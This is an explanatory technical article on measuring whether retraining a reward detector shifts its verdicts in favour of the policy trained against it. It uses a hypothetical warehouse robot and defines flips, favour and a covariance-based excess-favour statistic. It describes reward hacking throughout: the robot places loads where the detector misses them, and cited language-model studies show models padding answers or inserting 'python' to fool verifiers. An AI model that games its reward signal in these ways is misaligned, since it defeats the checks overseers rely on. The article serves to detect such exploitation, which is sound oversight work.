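# Testing whether a retrained concept detector's changes consistently favour the policy optimized against it

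## Detectors, retraining and the policy scored by them

A concept detector is a classifier trained to recognise instances of a concept, such as a blocked walkway, a finished task or a harmful reply. Engineers use these detectors in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward, a number that scores what the agent did. The detector supplies all or part of that number. Detectors make mistakes, so engineers retrain them from time to time, which can change the reward the agent earns.

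A hypothetical warehouse robot carries loads from shelves to packing stations. It earns a point for each delivery and loses a point whenever a detector, working from camera images, reports "blocks a walkway". Reaching the proper drop-off bays takes a long detour, and after some weeks of training the robot has learned to leave loads at the edge of a walkway, partly over the painted line, where the detector reports them only about half the time. Only some of these loads leave room for a pallet truck to pass. Warehouse staff complain that the detector also keeps reporting loads placed properly inside marked bays, so the engineers gather new images, ask people to relabel them, and retrain the detector. The new detector stops reporting the loads in the bays, as intended, but it also stops reporting nearly all the loads at the edge of the walkway.

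The robot's reward goes up overnight, although its behaviour hasn't changed. The old detector may have been too strict about edges as well as bays, so the robot now gets reward it should have received before. Or the retraining may have removed the penalty for bad behaviour.

### A fixed goal and a changing detector

Retraining changed the classifier that labels pictures as "blocks a walkway", but the written goal in the warehouse is still to deliver loads and not block walkways.

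Work on reward machines makes this division explicit. A reward machine is a small automaton that specifies which sequence of events earns reward, such as digging up gold and then bringing it to a depot. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the automaton yields no concrete rewards until a labelling function maps each step in the environment to the events that occurred in it. In the paper's running example, a mining robot cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. Its model gives one pyrite cell a 0.6 probability of being gold, so with a cut-off of 50% a dig there counts as gold. If retraining lowers that probability to 0.4, the same dig no longer counts, although the automaton and the word "gold" have not changed. In that set-up the true rewards remain available during training, so the mistake only confuses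 the robot about its progress. In the warehouse, the detector itself determines the penalty, so its mistakes directly affect what the robot learns. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) treats noise in the labelling function as the normal condition of real environments, since neither sensors nor AI models detect events perfectly.

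An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the reward, and will do so as readily through the detector's mistakes as through good work. An exploit is a case that the detector scores well for the policy but that should score badly under the intended concept, such as a load that blocks the walkway and goes unreported. The robot need not be trying to deceive the detector. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained real robots to shelve books and drape cloth, using an image classifier to judge success. They warn that a policy can reach states unlike anything in the classifier's training data and be wrongly labelled successful there. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports the same tendency in agents that relied on an uncertain vocabulary as if it were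 certain, which led to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour.

How far this can go is usually hard to measure, because nobody has the true reward to compare with. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could compute it exactly. A language model had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. One of their flawed scorers checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine it. The model learned to add unnecessary features, and late in training it would cite eight when three were enough. Its score under the flawed scorer ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

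A detector in that condition needs retraining, but there are also legitimate reasons to retrain before anyone finds an exploit. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies reward models, which are similar to concept detectors but score text by learned human preference. A reward model is trained on the starting policy's outputs, then has to score outputs that differ from them more and more as the policy changes. Retraining the reward model at intervals, with the old data reweighted to resemble the current policy's outputs, gave better results on summarization and chatbot tasks. A change to a detector during training is therefore not suspicious in itself.

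### Flips, and whom they favour

A flip is a case on which the old and new versions of the detector give different verdicts. People who study model updates already count flips, and they sort them by correctness. In the terms of *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a positive flip is a case the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, and a negative flip is the reverse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) writes the negative flip rate as

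NFR = Pr[c_new = 0 | c_old = 1],

where c is 1 if that version answers the case correctly and 0 if it doesn't. To compute this one needs the right answers. One does not need to know whether some policy profits from the change.

A flip is favourable if it raises the policy's reward. Identifying one requires knowing how the verdict enters the reward, but not what the right answer is. If the detector penalizes the policy, like the one in the warehouse, a flip is favourable when it removes a report. If the detector rewards the policy, like a classifier that reports "the book is on the shelf", a flip is favourable when it grants a success. With either kind of detector, a favourable flip can be correct or incorrect, and so can an unfavourable one, which gives four possible cases.

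| Flip | Penalizing detector ("blocks a walkway") | Rewarding detector ("book is on the shelf") |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, correct | Clears a load that left the walkway free | Grants a success it had wrongly denied |
| Favourable, wrong | Clears a load that does block the walkway | Counts a fallen book as shelved |
| Unfavourable, correct | Reports a blockage it used to miss | Withdraws a success it had wrongly granted |
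| Unfavourable, wrong | Reports a load that is in nobody's way | Denies a success it used to recognize |

The trouble starts with the top row. A penalizing detector is overbroad when it habitually flags cases that are not instances of the concept, like the loads in their marked bays. Correctly repairing this removes penalties, which raises the policy's score if the policy produces such cases. The same goes for repairing a success classifier that is too strict, such as one that misses books shelved spine inwards. An engineer who treated favourable flips as evidence of wrongdoing would therefore forbid the repair of any detector that was too harsh.

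### Three explanations for one batch of flips

If many of the flips from a retraining favour the robot, the simplest explanation is that the old detector was wrong about those cases and the new one is right.

Random error can also change a detector's verdicts. People misclick during tedious relabelling, and retraining a classifier on slightly different data shifts its verdicts a little on cases nobody was trying to fix. These errors don't depend on what the policy does, so some will favour it by chance and others will count against it.

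The remaining explanation is laundering, in which a change that moves the detector's boundary towards what the policy exploits is passed off as a correction. It can be deliberate, when someone under pressure to improve the delivery figures picks the convenient labels. It can also be unintentional. The new images come from the robot's own shifts, so they show many loads at the edge, in placements the robot has settled on over weeks because they look harmless on camera. A tired labeller looking at the same images may well label those placements harmless, and the engineers then report the result as a correction in good faith.

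Data that depend on the policy are fairly common in practice. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrains a reward model on comparisons between the updated policy's outputs and the previous policy's, to keep the reward model up to date with the policy it scores. This design is sensible and doesn't show that the reward model favours the policy, but it does let the policy influence its own reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a reward-learning process riggable when its expected result depends on the policy the agent follows, because the agent can then push it towards a reward that is easier to earn.

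Retraining can also be set up so that the detector's changes tend to go against the policy. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, describes a method that adds every state the policy visited to the classifier's training set as a failure, and updates the classifier after each iteration. Its verdicts will tend to flip from success to failure, presumably even for some real successes. Singh and colleagues chose the 25 to 75 images per run that the classifier rated most likely to be successes, and had people label them. This is a good way to find false positives but a poor way to find false negatives. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the operators recorded extra examples of both kinds of error for some tasks, so the corrections could go in either direction. The expected direction of honest retraining therefore depends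 on which mistakes the old detector made and which of them the engineers looked for.

### Why accuracy on a test set does not settle it

The obvious check, comparing both detectors' accuracy on images with trusted labels, can miss changes that favour the policy. Suppose the old detector misjudges 60 of 1,000 images of ordinary warehouse scenes and the new one misjudges 45, so accuracy rises from 94% to 95.5%. Retraining could produce this result by correcting 15 errors and introducing none, or by correcting 25 and introducing 10 at random. It could also correct 20, all for loads in bays, and introduce five, all for loads at the edge that really do block the way. Those five images are only 0.5% of the test set, but if the robot leaves 40% of its loads at the edge, the boundary change there is relevant to 40% of its deliveries.

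Experiments on training with faulty verifiers (programs or models that check an agent's output and give the reward) bear this out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic and planted errors in the verifier. Moderate random noise mostly slowed training. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model started writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that it ended up solving 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. The error rate at the start of training did not predict such outcomes. In one comparison, an asymmetric error pattern led to collapse, while its symmetric counterpart led only to a plateau despite a higher error rate. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and similarly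 concluded that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified class of policies, wrong rewards have a negligible effect on training when they fall on outputs the policy hardly ever produces. Some wrong rewards even help, by steering the policy away from mediocre outputs on which it would otherwise get stuck. The effect of a detector's errors therefore depends on the policy being trained, which accuracy on a fixed test set does not take into account.

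### The question to test

The warehouse engineers need to answer three questions. Do the flips favour the optimized policy, the one trained to score well by the old detector? Do they favour it more than flips from honest retraining would? And is the favour justified, meaning that the cases now cleared should never have counted against the robot? The first question requires a measure of favour, roughly the average change in a fixed policy's reward when the new detector replaces the old one. The third requires people to judge the cases without knowing what either detector reported or how the verdict would affect the robot's reward. A "yes" to the first question alone means very little, because repairing any overbroad detector whose false alarms had been lowering the robot's reward would produce the same result.

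No standard published test covers all of this, but the parts exist in separate work on model updates, verifier errors and reward learning. The closest published protocol is probably the one in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026). Jev is a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that a chatbot's reply is harmful, and Lee, Moon and colleagues used it as a reward for training language models. When a new version came out, they rescored 4,324 stored items with it. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of the items, depending on the dataset. On one set with 267 harmful replies, the old version confidently passed 30 of them as safe and the new version passed 29. Neither version made a confident false alarm on that set. The protocol also calls for new training runs under the new version, to see whether it confidently passes more of the policy's harmful replies as safe.

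The protocol checks much more than most people do, and it establishes the direction of the judge's errors. But roughly 30 to 80 verdicts must have changed between the versions, and the protocol does not sort them by whether they raise the reward of the policy trained against the old version. The changes could favour that policy even though the number of misses is almost constant, if the new misses are on outputs the policy tends to produce and the repaired ones are on outputs it doesn't.

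The gap is wider for robots. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reviewed roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies and found that the question of how far a policy can be optimized against a learned verifier before the score stops tracking the task is "largely undeveloped". They also note that a one-time correction stops holding after the next round of training, because the policy shifts towards the verifier's remaining errors. The warehouse engineers can therefore expect to retrain the detector again, and to have to check whether each new version's changes favour the policy.

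## Measuring how far a detector's changes favour a policy

Measuring favour starts with a subtraction. For any case x, such as a load left in a particular spot, let

d(x) = new reward on x − old reward on x.

For the warehouse robot, d is +1 if the old detector reports the load and the new one doesn't, −1 if only the new one reports it, and 0 if the two agree. A favourable flip is a case where d is above zero.

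Favour, F, is the average of d over the cases that a fixed policy produces. Each case counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it, so a flip on one of the robot's usual placements adds much more to F than a flip on a rare one.

F is also the difference between two averages that engineers usually track anyway. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the return of a policy π under a reward R, J(π, R), as the average of R over the states and actions that π visits, with later steps given less weight. Replacing the detector doesn't change what a fixed policy visits, so

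F(π) = J(π, new) − J(π, old).

### Keeping the detector's change apart from the policy's

After retraining a detector, engineers normally train the policy against it, and then compare the reward at the end with the reward before they started. Write π₀ for the policy before this extra training and π₁ for the policy after it. The total change is

J(π₁, new) − J(π₀, old) = F(π₀) + [J(π₁, new) − J(π₀, new)].

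The part in brackets is the gain from re-optimization, which is what the policy earns by adapting to the new detector.

Suppose the old detector reports 30% of the robot's loads, so the robot's reward after penalties is 0.70 per load. The new detector reports only 5% of the same loads, which raises the reward to 0.95, and further training brings it to 0.97. If the new detector is instead stricter and reports 45% of the same loads, the reward drops to 0.55, then climbs to 0.97 as the robot learns to take the detour to the proper bays. The total change is +0.27 in both cases, but F is +0.25 with the lenient detector and −0.15 with the strict one. The total alone doesn't show whether the reward rose mainly because the detector reported fewer loads or because the robot learned to use the proper bays.

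The gain from re-optimization also depends on choices unrelated to the detector. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of retraining a reward model and re-optimizing a language model against it, with a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Restarting the language model from its original version in every round was the most reliable method. When they continued from the latest version and used only a sample of the accumulated preference data, the language model failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, and its average score from the larger reward model stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Two teams with identical detectors could therefore report very different totals. To compute F, engineers only have to score π₀'s cases twice, before any further training.

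### Excess favour

A positive F may only mean that the new detector is more lenient with everyone. To find out whether it is more lenient with the optimized policy in particular, one needs a reference policy, meaning one that nobody optimized against the old detector. This is usually the policy from before optimization. Excess favour is the difference

T = F(optimized policy) − F(reference policy).

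T is also the change in the optimized policy's lead over the reference policy. If that lead was 0.40 under the old detector and is 0.60 under the new one, T is 0.20.

T can be rewritten to show where it comes from. Let p(x) be how often the reference policy produces case x and q(x) how often the optimized policy does, and let w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A case with w = 3 is one that the optimized policy produces three times as often. Averaging d over the optimized policy's cases is the same as averaging w·d over the reference policy's cases, because p(x)·w(x) = q(x). Writing E for an average over the reference policy's cases,

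T = E[w·d] − E[d].

The average of w itself is 1, since the frequencies q(x) add up to 1. One can therefore multiply the last term by E[w] without changing it:

T = E[w·d] − E[w]·E[d] = Cov(w, d).

So excess favour is the covariance, over the reference policy's cases, between how much the detector's verdict on a case changed and how much more likely optimization made the policy to produce that case. It is positive if the new detector's verdicts became more favourable on the cases that the policy had learned to produce more often.

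In an invented example, the reference policy produces four cases, A to D, equally often. Retraining the detector removes a penalty from A and adds one to D.

| Case | Reference policy | Optimized policy | w | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.55 | 2.2 | +1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −1 |

The optimized policy's favour is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. The reference policy's is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so T = 0.50. The covariance gives the same answer, because the average of w·d is (2.2 − 0.2)/4 = 0.50 and the average of d is zero. Counting flips would make the retraining look balanced, since there is one in each direction.

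If the new detector were equally lenient everywhere, with d at +0.5 in all four rows, for example, both policies would gain 0.5 and T would be zero. But loosening a detector's cut-off normally clears only borderline cases, and a policy trained against the detector may well produce unusually many of them, like the loads at the edge of the walkway. T can then be positive even though the engineers changed a single number that applies to every policy.

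T also doesn't depend on which verdicts are right. If loads of type A never blocked anything, removing the penalty fixed an error in the detector, but T is still 0.50.

The size of T is limited by how far the policy has moved. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here are 0.75 for w and 0.71 for d, so T could not have exceeded 0.53. Excess favour can't be large for a policy that has barely left its starting point, but a few flipped verdicts may be enough to make it large for a heavily optimized one. The variance of w is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' cases, and Laidlaw and colleagues penalize its square root during training to keep a policy close to its starting point.

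The covariance formula only works if the reference policy sometimes produces every case that the optimized policy produces. Laidlaw and colleagues assume the same condition for their main theorem. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars rewarded for average traffic speed learned to block motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. With a reference policy modelled on human driving, w would be enormous for those cases, and an estimate based on reweighted human driving would depend on a few rare moments. It is safer to compute F separately on each policy's own cases and subtract. The definition of T requires nothing more, and the covariance then only helps explain the result.

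### Why a distance between rewards is not enough

Researchers already have ways to compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the best-known one, called EPIC. It first strips out potential shaping, a kind of bonus for moving towards promising states that cannot change which policy is best. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen spread of cases, and converts it into a distance,

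√(1 − ρ) / √2,

which runs from 0, when the rewards agree up to a constant and a positive scale, to 1, when they are exact opposites.

The EPIC distance is symmetric, so it is the same for an update and its rollback. Suppose that in the four-case example the old detector penalized only A and the new one penalizes only D. If each case is a single choice from the same starting point, with nothing depending on later steps, the EPIC distance over the four cases is 0.82 in both directions. But T is +0.50 for the update and −0.50 for the rollback.

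A small EPIC distance is still informative, because Gleave and colleagues prove that the best policy for one reward then does nearly as well as possible under the other. This guarantee weakens when the best policies concentrate on cases that the chosen spread rarely includes, as a policy does when it has found an exploit. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss across all policies, rather than only the best ones. They construct a family of distances that gives both bounds. These distances measure how much a reward changed better than EPIC does, but they too are symmetric by definition.

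How well a reward model works for training can depend on the policy, which is a more general reason to name it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that trains one language model efficiently can score another model's likely outputs so similarly that training hardly progresses. Neither a comparison of two detectors that doesn't mention a policy nor accuracy on a fixed test set can account for this.

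### Estimating T from samples

The engineers don't know the exact frequencies p and q, so they must estimate T from a sample. They could take 200 delivery orders, have each policy carry out every order five times, and store the images. They would then score every image with both versions of the detector and subtract to get d. For each order, they would subtract the reference policy's average d from the optimized policy's. The average of these 200 differences is the estimate of T.

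Flips tend to be rare, so the sample has to be fairly large. If the two versions disagree on 1% of each policy's cases, a sample of 1,000 cases per policy contains about ten flips for each policy. The standard error of T is then roughly 0.0045, so a true T of 0.01 would be hard to tell from zero.

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the estimate. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) illustrates the idea with Ronald Fisher's tea experiment, in which a colleague tastes eight cups and tries to pick out the four where Fisher poured the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so a guesser gets them all right with probability 1/70. In the warehouse, the labels to shuffle are "optimized" and "reference". If the change in the detector has nothing to do with which policy produced a case, swapping these labels among the ten cases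 from one order should make no difference. The engineers shuffle the labels within every order and recompute T, and they do this 999 times. If 14 of the shuffles give a T at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 15/1,000, or 0.015, because the real labelling counts as one of the thousand.

They should shuffle only within orders, because some orders, such as deliveries to a cramped corner, may produce more flips whoever makes the delivery. Shuffling across orders would mix this effect with the one they want to measure.

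The test is exact if d has the same distribution for both policies, but T compares only their averages. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that when the averages are equal but the spreads differ, the test can reject far too often unless the two samples are the same size. Unequal spreads are likely here, because flips may be much more common among the optimized policy's cases. Suppose 20% of its cases flip and 2% of the reference policy's do, half in each direction, so that the true value of T is zero. With 100 cases from the optimized policy and 900 from the reference policy, shuffled as a single pool, a one-sided test at the 5% level would give false alarms about 23% of the time. With equal samples, such as 500 cases from each policy, this excess disappears as the samples grow. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) develops the other remedy, which is to divide T by its standard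 error, recalculated for each shuffle.

Repeated attempts at the same order can also be nearly identical. If a robot always puts the load in the same place, five attempts give little more information than one. In that case the engineers should swap all of one policy's attempts at an order with all of the other's, which flips the sign of that order's difference.

A plausible range for T can be estimated by resampling orders. Each resample draws 200 orders at random with replacement and recomputes T. After a few thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the values gives the range. Drawing individual images instead would treat near-copies as independent evidence and make the range too narrow. The range accounts only for the choice of orders, not for variation between retrainings. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different detector, and thus a different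 T.

A small p-value shows that the new detector treats the two policies differently, but it doesn't show laundering, partly because honest retraining can also produce a nonzero T.

### Which policy to compare with

The choice of reference policy can change the sign of T. A robot that moved at random would almost never leave a load in a marked bay. If it were the reference, fixing the false reports in the bays would seem to favour the optimized robot specifically, even though the fix helps any robot that does the job. The reference policy should therefore be reasonably competent but not shaped by the old detector's mistakes.

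Laidlaw and colleagues face a similar choice, since they judge a reward by how well it correlates with the true goal across the cases that arise under a "base policy". They chose this policy to suit each setting, using a standard model of human driving for traffic and the language model before reinforcement learning for chatbots. For the warehouse, the base policy could be human staff making deliveries with trolleys, or the robot's policy before the detector's penalty was added to its training.

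The policy from before optimization is a convenient reference, but it may be clumsy, in which case T partly reflects how much better the robot has become at its job. If they have the resources, the engineers should compute T against both the early robot and the human staff. If T is large against the early robot and near zero against the staff, it probably reflects the robot's improvement at its job. If T is large against both, the detector's changes favour something specific to the optimized policy.

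### Scores on a continuous scale

When a detector's verdict is either "blocked" or "not blocked", the penalty is fixed, so rewards are comparable across versions. Reward model scores, however, have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every new score raises F for every policy but cancels out of T. Rescaling the scores can change T even though the model still ranks every output as before. For example, if the new version doubles all scores, an optimized policy that led by 0.3 now leads by 0.6, so T is 0.3.

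Wolf and colleagues rescale each reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one before comparing them. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) instead rescales scores using the lowest and highest that each reward system gave, which makes the result sensitive to a single extreme score.

Engineers should standardize both versions of the detector on the reference policy's cases. The reference policy's F is then zero by construction, and T equals the optimized policy's F. If they used the optimized policy's own cases instead, its average would be zero under both versions, and its F would be zero whatever the retraining did. The raw numbers are also worth reporting because scale affects training. Doubling a reward model's scores, for example, doubles its weight relative to any other term in the reward.

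### Policies that are still changing

A retrained detector can favour what a policy is about to do more than what it does now. Suppose the robot leaves 1% of its loads in front of a fire door, and the new detector doesn't flag them. This adds at most 0.01 to F. If another two weeks of training against the old detector would have raised that share to 30%, the change matters much more than the current F indicates.

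To catch this, engineers can continue training a copy of the policy against the old detector, preferably in simulation, saving checkpoints (copies at successive stages) and computing T for each. If T rises steadily, the detector's changes favour the direction in which the old reward was pushing the policy.

It is tempting to use checkpoints trained against the new detector instead, since these already exist, but they give a biased answer. Let π₀ be the best possible policy under the old detector and π₁ the best under the new one. Then

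F(π₁) − F(π₀) = [J(π₁, new) − J(π₀, new)] + [J(π₀, old) − J(π₁, old)].

Neither bracket can be negative, because each policy is the best under its own detector. Any change to the detector, even a random one, therefore favours the new policy at least as much as the old one. Training in practice only approximates the best policy, but the bias is in the same direction. These checkpoints are still useful when compared with a control, such as checkpoints trained in the same way against a second detector, retrained with a different random seed.

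### Testing the policy's improvement instead

Wan and colleagues propose a similar-looking measure, but theirs estimates how much of a policy's gain is real. They score the first and last checkpoints of a training run with the verifier used in training, and call the difference Δproxy. They then score the same two checkpoints with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against, and call that difference Δpanel. The ratio Δpanel/Δproxy is the fraction of the gain that also appears in the panel's scores. A ratio of 1 means that the panel's scores rose as much as the training verifier's, 0 means that they did not change, and a negative ratio means that they fell. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both differences too, because the ratio becomes unstable when Δproxy is small.

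The evidence behind the proposal comes from language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a verifier that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models also scored the answers. With a weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria that the weak verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a strong verifier, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

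A panel can miss the same flaws as the training verifier. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel's three judges the same list of criteria, they preferred the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the list, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

T and the ratio are closely related arithmetically. If the retrained detector replaces the panel and the first checkpoint is the reference policy, then Δpanel − Δproxy is T, and the ratio is 1 + T/Δproxy. The ratio tests the policy's improvement and assumes that the panel is the better judge, whereas T tests the change between the two versions of the detector without assuming that either is the better judge.

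Computing both would help the engineers. Suppose the optimized robot leads the early one by 0.40 under the old detector, but by only 0.10 according to a panel of independent verifiers. The ratio is 0.25, so most of the robot's apparent progress came from the old detector's mistakes. Correcting those mistakes should have shrunk the lead. If the lead grows to 0.60 under the retrained detector, T is +0.20, and retraining has moved the detector further from the panel, in the robot's favour.

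## When labelling errors scatter and when they lean

The warehouse engineers' new labels will contain mistakes even if everyone involved is careful and honest. If these mistakes scatter, with about as many in each direction, their effects on the robot's reward will cancel out for some kinds of labelling error but not for others.

### How wrong labels move the boundary

Some loads are hard to judge from an image, so let p(x) be the probability that a load that looks like x really blocks the walkway. An ideal detector with unlimited training images learns what fraction of images like x are labelled "blocks", and reports the load if that fraction is more than half. With perfect labels, the fraction equals p(x), so the detector's boundary is where p(x) = 0.5.

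Now suppose that labellers get a fraction e of the images wrong, in both directions alike. An image carries the label "blocks" if the load is a blockage and the labeller was right, or if it isn't and the labeller was wrong. The learned probability is therefore

(1 − e)·p(x) + e·(1 − p(x)) = (1 − 2e)·p(x) + e.

If the error rate e is 0.2, a load with p = 0.9 gets a learned probability of 0.74 and a load with p = 0.1 gets 0.26. The detector becomes less confident, but the boundary does not move, because a load with p = 0.5 still gets 0.5. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) notes that the boundary stays the same for any error rate up to one half.

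Errors in one direction do move the boundary. If labellers call 20% of harmless loads blockages and never make the opposite mistake, the learned probability is 0.8·p(x) + 0.2, which reaches one half at p = 0.375. The detector then reports some loads that probably leave the walkway free. If labellers instead miss 20% of real blockages and raise no false alarms, the learned probability is 0.8·p(x), and the boundary moves to p = 0.625. In general, with a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate b, it lies at

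p = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b),

which is 0.5 only if a and b are equal. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, use the same mixture of right and wrong labels for medical diagnoses. Their main assumption is that a + b is below 1, meaning that the recorded diagnosis is better than a guess.

Labellers who miss blockages at the same rate for everyone can still produce excess favour. Suppose 30% of the optimized robot's loads have a p between 0.5 and 0.625, compared with 5% of the loads that human staff leave. The old detector reported all of these loads and the new one reports none, so T is 0.25, even though most of these loads are blockages.

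Training has also turned random errors into systematic ones. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, given the right answer, it doesn't depend on the case, and systematic if it does. The labellers' misses were random in this sense, and a robot can't learn to cause random errors. But the detector clears every load in that band, so a robot can learn to leave its loads there.

### Errors that depend on the image

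*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) sorts label noise by what the error rate depends on.

| Noise | The error rate depends on | Effect on the ideal boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | None, below a rate of one half |
| Class-dependent | The right answer | Moves unless both rates are equal |
| Feature-dependent | What the image shows | Moves wherever errors in one direction outweigh the other enough to change the majority label |

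*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that feature-dependent noise leaves the boundary in place if, for each image, errors are equally likely in both directions. For example, labellers may get 30% of the images from a dark corner wrong and only 2% of the rest. If they are as likely to miss a blockage there as to report one that doesn't exist, the engineers only need more images of that corner.

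One-way errors do the most damage near the boundary. If a load has probability p of being a blockage and labellers miss a fraction b of blockages, the probability that it is labelled a blockage falls below one half once b exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). For a load with p = 0.95, labellers would have to miss 47% of such blockages, but for one with p = 0.52, missing 4% is enough. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise* (Oyen, 2022) reports a consistent result, that noise concentrated where a boundary can move harms a classifier even at low rates. If labellers are slightly lenient about loads at the edge of the walkway, most of those loads can fall below one half with little change in the labels' overall error rate.

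Noise that varies between images also makes two detectors harder to compare. Suppose detector A misjudges 4% of the test images, all in good light with perfect labels, and detector B misjudges 6%, all in the dark corner, where labellers get 40% wrong. Many of B's mistakes match a wrong label, so they lower its measured accuracy by only 1.2 points (6% × (0.6 − 0.4)). A's mistakes lower its measured accuracy by 4 points, so B looks better even though it makes more mistakes. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only uniform, symmetric noise rules out such reversals in every case.

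### Errors that depend on who benefits

Epidemiologists draw a distinction closer to the engineers' worry. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls misclassification non-differential if it is equally likely in the groups being compared. For example, a study might misrecord illness equally often among people exposed to a pesticide and people who weren't. Misclassification is differential if the chance of a mistake differs between the groups.

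Laundering is differential misclassification, in which the errors depend on the policy's stake in the case. Labellers might miss 20% of real blockages among the robot's loads and none among the staff's. If a robot's load and a staff load each have a 0.6 probability of being in the way, the detector learns a probability of 0.48 for the robot's and 0.60 for the staff's. With a threshold of 0.5, it clears the robot's load and reports the staff's. This happens only if the detector can tell the loads apart, perhaps because the robot always sets its loads down at the same angle. If it can't, and half the training images come from each source, it learns an average miss rate of 10%. The true probability at which it starts reporting a load then rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 for both sources.

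Differential errors can arise without anyone intending them. Another document from the same agency, *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, describes interviewer bias, in which interviewers who know who was exposed probe for illness differently, whether or not they mean to. A labeller who recognizes the robot's loads and knows that the delivery figures are poor could be biased in the same way. The robot's behaviour can also cause differential errors by changing which images the labellers see.

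An accurate classifier can still make differential errors. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, examined Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, on 448,000 comments that people had also rated. It was right 92% of the time, but it disproportionately misclassified comments as toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity, though the correlation was only 0.12. When the researchers used Perspective's classifications to study which comments are toxic, they found a relationship between toxicity and the number of likes that wasn't detectable with the human ratings.

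Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, suggest a way to deal with such errors when nobody knows how large they are. They studied tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which developers train on arrests because they can't observe offences. They asked how many offences in one racial group would have to have gone without an arrest to overturn a conclusion about the tool's fairness, rather than estimating how many actually had. In some cases a small number was enough. The warehouse engineers could likewise work out how many of the "harmless" labels at the edge would have to be wrong for the new detector's leniency there to be a mistake.

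### Random changes to verdicts

Errors can also affect the verdicts directly, not only through training. Suppose the new detector is the old one with a fault that reverses 5% of its verdicts at random. If the old detector had accepted 900 of the robot's 1,000 loads and penalized 100, the robot loses 45 acceptances and gains 5. Its favour is −0.04, even though the fault has nothing to do with the robot.

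If a detector accepts a share A of a policy's cases and a fault reverses a random share e of the verdicts, the policy's favour is e·(1 − 2A). Random reversals therefore lower the score of a policy with more than half its cases accepted, because they remove more acceptances than they add. For a reference policy with 500 acceptances out of 1,000, they remove 25 and add 25, so its favour is zero and T is −0.04. If T were zero in this case, something else would have offset the robot's loss from the fault.

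Engineers should therefore divide favourable flips by the number of penalized loads and unfavourable flips by the number of accepted loads, because only those loads can flip in each direction. The fault cleared 5 of the robot's 100 penalized loads and 25 of the reference policy's 500, which is 5% of each, so it affected the two policies equally. Raw counts can also hide a change. If the new detector cleared 45 of the robot's penalized loads and penalized 45 previously accepted ones, the counts would balance even though 45% of the penalties and only 5% of the acceptances had been reversed.

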